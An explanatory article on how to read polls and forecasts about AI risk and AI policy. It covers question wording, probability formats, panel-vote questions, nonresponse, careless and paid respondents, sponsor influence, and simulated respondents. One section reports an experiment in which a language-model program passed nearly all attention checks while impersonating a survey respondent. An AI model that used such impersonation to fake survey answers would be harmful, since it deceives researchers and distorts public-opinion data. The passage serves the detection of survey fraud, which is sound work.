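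The largest gap is on good and harm, where the questions clearly differed. Monmouth described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may bring hostile robots to mind. Rethink Priorities offered more degrees of good and harm, so people who leaned slightly one way didn't have to call the two equal. Only 19% of its respondents chose the middle option, compared with 46% of Monmouth's.

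The word "concerned" can be ambiguous in a survey question. In September 2026, 73% of Quinnipiac University Poll respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. When YouGov asked a similar question in 2023, Rethink Priorities pointed out that people might be rating how likely the outcome is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel. Rethink Priorities asked about likelihood and worry separately, and estimated that 22% of adults thought human extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 50 years and that 72% worried little or not at all about AI's negative effects in daily life. Those estimates are old, but the same ambiguity applies to the Quinnipiac result, which doesn't show that 73% of Americans expect a disaster.

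### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

The largest wording effect in this field appears in the Forecasting Research Institute's report on its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The institute asked 912 college graduates for the probability that humanity goes extinct by 2100. Their median answer was 5%, between the superforecasters' 1% and the experts' 6%.

In a follow-up survey, the institute gave people from the same sample ten examples of known probabilities, then asked them to answer as "1 in X" instead of as a percentage. The examples ranged from a coin landing tails (1 in 2) to a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and included death by lightning (1 in 300,000). The median estimate for extinction overall fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. For extinction caused by AI, it fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

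In a world of eight billion people, a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, and a 1-in-15-million chance means about 530. Both estimates came from the same group of people, but a government that compares the cost of an AI rule with its expected benefit would reach opposite conclusions depending on which one it used.

The institute changed both the answer format and the examples at once, so the experiment doesn't show which caused the effect. A better design would randomly assign people to four groups, one for each combination of format (percentages or "1 in X") and examples (with or without). The follow-up also used people who had already answered once, and some may have taken the new format as a hint that their first answer was too high.

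Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described a further survey in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The researchers removed the lowest examples, and several people picked the lowest number left. Those people may have meant "very unlikely" without having a particular number in mind. If so, the 1 in 15 million is no better an estimate than the 5%.

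Officials may have the same trouble. Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about the risk of AI causing human extinction and put the chance at about 15%.

At the time of that conversation, the institute hadn't yet tried the second format on experts or superforecasters. Their answers would probably change less, since they are used to probabilities and many had already thought about the question. But the public's answers changed so much that even a far smaller effect would matter. If the experts' estimate fell by a factor only a thousandth as large as the public's, their 6% would become 0.008%.

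Researchers can test which format is more accurate without waiting until 2100, by trying both on rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning or bee stings. Karger said early results from such a study showed differences between formats. Until more is known, there is particular reason to distrust very small probabilities, including forecasts of a treaty that almost nobody expects. A forecast of 40% or 60% is less vulnerable to the choice of format, because people have more practice with such numbers and there is less room for answers to differ by a huge factor.

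### A slow scenario with robots in it

LEAP's first survey, in summer 2025, led to a dispute about one question and how the Forecasting Research Institute reported it. Panelists read three scenarios for AI's capabilities at the end of 2030, then predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would say at that time that each scenario best matched reality. The last row of the table gives the experts' average prediction, with the middle figure calculated from the other two.

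| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software work | AI can do about half of the day-long jobs | AI can do nearly all jobs of up to five days | No human freelancer outperforms AI |
| Science | Good literature reviews, few new solutions | Fast but incremental advances, with human assistants | Years of research in days, weeks or months |
| Household robots | Make coffee and load dishwashers in some homes, slowly | Do so in any US home as fast as most people | Do the dishes in any home and repair the plumbing |
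| Predicted share of panelists | 28% | 49% | 23% |

A critic argued that even the lowest option, the "slow" scenario, required remarkable progress, so panelists who expected much less had no way to say so. Calling it "slow" might also make panelists see such progress as the minimum.

A member of the research team replied that the question asked for the best match, so "slow" included anything slower. The instructions told panelists that reasonable people might disagree with the labels. More scenarios would have lengthened an already long question, and other LEAP questions covered a wider range of outcomes. Some panelists had complained that the slow scenario had already happened. But the researcher agreed that the report should say "best matching" when giving the results.

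This is a decent defense of the question, but it doesn't help someone who sees only the 28% figure, which covers both a future in which AI stalls and one in which robots load dishwashers. The original version of *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* added to the confusion by describing the slow scenario as having "few improvements in capabilities relative to today".

Progress since then has weakened the complaint that the scenario was too ambitious, at least for science. By late 2026, AI had proved conjectures that mathematicians had worked on for decades, which goes well beyond "few new solutions". The institute could test whether the labels affect answers by giving a random half of the panel a fourth option, such as "almost no progress".

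### A share of panelists is not a probability

The more serious error was that the original report gave the average expert's view as a "23% chance" that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario, when panelists had predicted a share of votes. Similarly, a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

If q is a panelist's probability of rapid progress, a is the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if it happened, and b is the share that would choose it even if it didn't, then

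predicted share = q × a + (1 − q) × b

Suppose someone thinks rapid progress has only a 10% chance, that 85% of the panel would recognize it, and that 15% would see it even if it hadn't happened. Their predicted share is

0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90 × 0.15 = 0.22

which is almost the published average. Someone who was sure that rapid progress wouldn't happen, but expected 23% of colleagues to say it had, would answer 23%. So would someone who gave it a 23% chance and expected the panel to be unanimous and right. The published number can't distinguish between these people.

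The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. The first panelist should say 22% if the penalty is the squared error, but 15% if it is the absolute error, because 15% is the share they expect in the more likely case. Few people would work this out during a survey, and at least one superforecaster later admitted answering as if the question were about the probability of the scenario. Others may have done the same, so the results probably mix answers to different questions.

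In a 2023 poll, Rethink Priorities asked people both for their own views and for their guesses about what others thought. It estimated that 9% of adults thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years. The average guess at this share was 18%, so reporting the guess as the actual share would have doubled the apparent level of fear.

The institute chose a panel vote because it gives a definite result. People in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, and a direct question about the scenarios would then have no agreed answer to score. Karger also argued that it is useful to know what a stubborn panelist expects everyone else to say. He considered the effect on the report small, since the question was one of 18 and the report's five main findings each rested on several pieces of evidence.

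Those are fair points, but the need for a scorable question doesn't justify leaving out a direct one. Panelists could first give their own probability, which is what most readers want to know, and then predict the panel's vote, which can be scored.

By December 2, 2025, the institute had corrected the report and its online announcement to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. A blog post by Wladawsky-Berger (2025) that month still repeated the old version, giving the figure as a "23% chance".

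A LEAP question from spring 2026 handles the problem better. Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The median expert's answer was 80%, which is an actual probability. It still depends on beliefs about the panel as well as about AI, but majority agreement is a clear event, and a few panelists are more likely to dissent than the panel as a whole is to be wrong.

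The same mistake would be easy to make with AI rules. "Experts expect 30% of governments to license AI developers" doesn't mean that any particular government has a 30% chance of doing so.

### The people who don't answer

A low response rate causes bias only if the people who answer differ from those who don't:

error = share who didn't answer × (respondents' result − nonrespondents' result)

AP-NORC's panel gets responses from about 7% of the people NORC tries to recruit and interview. If 64% of respondents and 54% of nonrespondents think AI is developing too fast, the poll's figure is about nine points too high (0.93 × 10). If the two groups differ by one point, the error is less than one point.

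Researchers rarely know what nonrespondents think, but they can look for clues. They can compare people who answered at once with those who needed three reminders, since late respondents may resemble people who never answered. They can also offer a random group of refusers more money to complete a two-minute version of the survey. And they can ask a question that official figures also cover, such as whether people voted, and compare the results.

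Expert studies also need to be checked for who takes part. The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament on existential risk lasted for months, and 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. That movement has long treated AI as a possible threat to humanity, so some of the gap between the experts' estimate of 6% and the superforecasters' 1% may reflect which experts volunteer for such a tournament rather than their expertise. The movement also attracts people who have studied these risks closely, so ties to it don't by themselves make the experts' estimates wrong.

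### Careless respondents and interested sponsors

Opt-in panels pay people for each survey, which gives them a reason to click through quickly. Rethink Priorities started with 2,523 respondents and kept the 2,444 who agreed to take part, answered the questions and passed its attention checks. The Maryland briefed survey used similar checks.

Careless answers distort small percentages much more than large ones. Suppose 5% of a sample choose at random between yes and no. If 80% of the attentive respondents support a rule, the published figure will be

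0.95 × 80 + 0.05 × 50 = 78.5%

which hardly matters. But if only 1% of attentive respondents hold some unusual view, the published figure will be

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 50 ≈ 3.5%

so most of the people who appear to hold the view won't have read the question. Large majorities for AI rules are fairly safe from this problem. Claims about tiny groups, such as the 4% in Quinnipiac's poll who called guardrails "not important at all", are less so.

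Interest groups commission polls to influence legislators, and they can leave unfavorable ones unpublished. Repeating the same poll and keeping the best result would help them little. With a margin of error of three points, the highest of five identical polls would on average be only about two points above the truth. Choosing among wordings is much more effective, as the 27-point range in the autumn polls suggests. The full questionnaire therefore matters more than the sponsor's name, although a sponsor's known goal is a good reason to read the questionnaire closely. Pollsters without a cause to promote also have incentives. Rasmussen pays for its own polls and earns money from subscriptions and advertising, so it benefits from results that make news.

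### Answers written by language models

Survey researchers use attention checks on the assumption that a person who reads carefully will pass and a program won't. In November 2025, the political scientist Sean Westwood published an experiment in the journal PNAS that undermined this assumption. His program, built on a language model, passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks. It stuck to an invented identity, kept track of its earlier answers and wrote in a style that suited the identity.

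Westwood also calculated that between 10 and 52 fake responses could have changed which candidate led in seven national polls before the 2024 US presidential election. Polls on AI rules usually have larger majorities. In the AI Policy Institute's chip poll, it would take more than 540 fake responses opposing the AI OVERWATCH Act to reverse the 66% to 13% majority for it. A few dozen could still change the order of the three bills or create a party gap where none exists.

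Most fake answers probably come from people who want the payment for taking part and don't care about the topic. The programs they use to answer would add a language model's opinions to the poll, and if many people use similar models, the errors won't cancel out. This matters especially for polls about AI, because developers train their models to discuss AI in certain ways.

Prolific, which supplied respondents for both Rethink Priorities and the tournament's public survey, now offers researchers checks meant to catch AI-written text and automated respondents. These checks need constant updating as the programs they target improve. Probability panels are better protected against mass fraud because people can join only through an invitation sent to a real household, but a genuine member can still let a chatbot fill in the questionnaire. To check an important result, a pollster could interview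 a random part of the sample by phone or in person and compare the answers.

### Simulated respondents

Some researchers openly use language models in place of respondents. They describe a person to the model, such as a 45-year-old Republican nurse in Ohio, and ask how that person would answer. A thousand simulated interviews cost little and take minutes.

How well a language model predicts a person's survey answers depends on how much information it has about them. In 2024, a team led by Joon Sung Park at Stanford University interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. The model then predicted each person's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey that includes many policy questions. Its predictions were correct about 69% of the time, while the participants repeated their own answers about 81% of the time when asked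 again two weeks later. The model's accuracy was therefore 85% of the participants' own consistency, which is impressive, but the researchers had to interview each participant first.

Short descriptions of the people being simulated give worse results. James Bisbee and colleagues, also in 2024, had ChatGPT play respondents from a US election survey and rate social groups. The averages were close to the real ones, but the simulated answers varied too little, and the same instructions produced different results a few months later. A simulated survey with so little variation would hide disagreements that matter for AI rules, such as the one among CFR's experts over who will be able to build frontier AI.

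Both studies used models that are now old, and newer ones may do better. A test on AI policy would need a poll published after the model's training ended, because otherwise the model might reproduce the result from its training data. Simulations are already useful for finding confusing questions before a survey starts, but they are a poor substitute for asking people about a new chip bill, since the simulated answers would be based mostly on what similar people thought about older issues.

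### A checklist for published results

- Find the exact question and all the answer options. If the pollster hasn't published them, treat the percentage as a rough impression.
- Check whether respondents said what they want, what they expect, or what they think other people will say.
- See whether the question mentioned a cost or offered a reasonable alternative, and whether respondents would have seen the cost as a cost.
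- Look up who was in the sample, how the researchers found them, how many declined or dropped out, and when they answered.
- Check whether the margin of error allows for weighting.
- Find out who paid, and read a sponsor's questions with its goals in mind.
- For online panels, look for checks against careless and automated answers, and be most suspicious of small percentages and very small probabilities.
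- Look for another organization's poll with different wording, and rely mainly on what both polls found.
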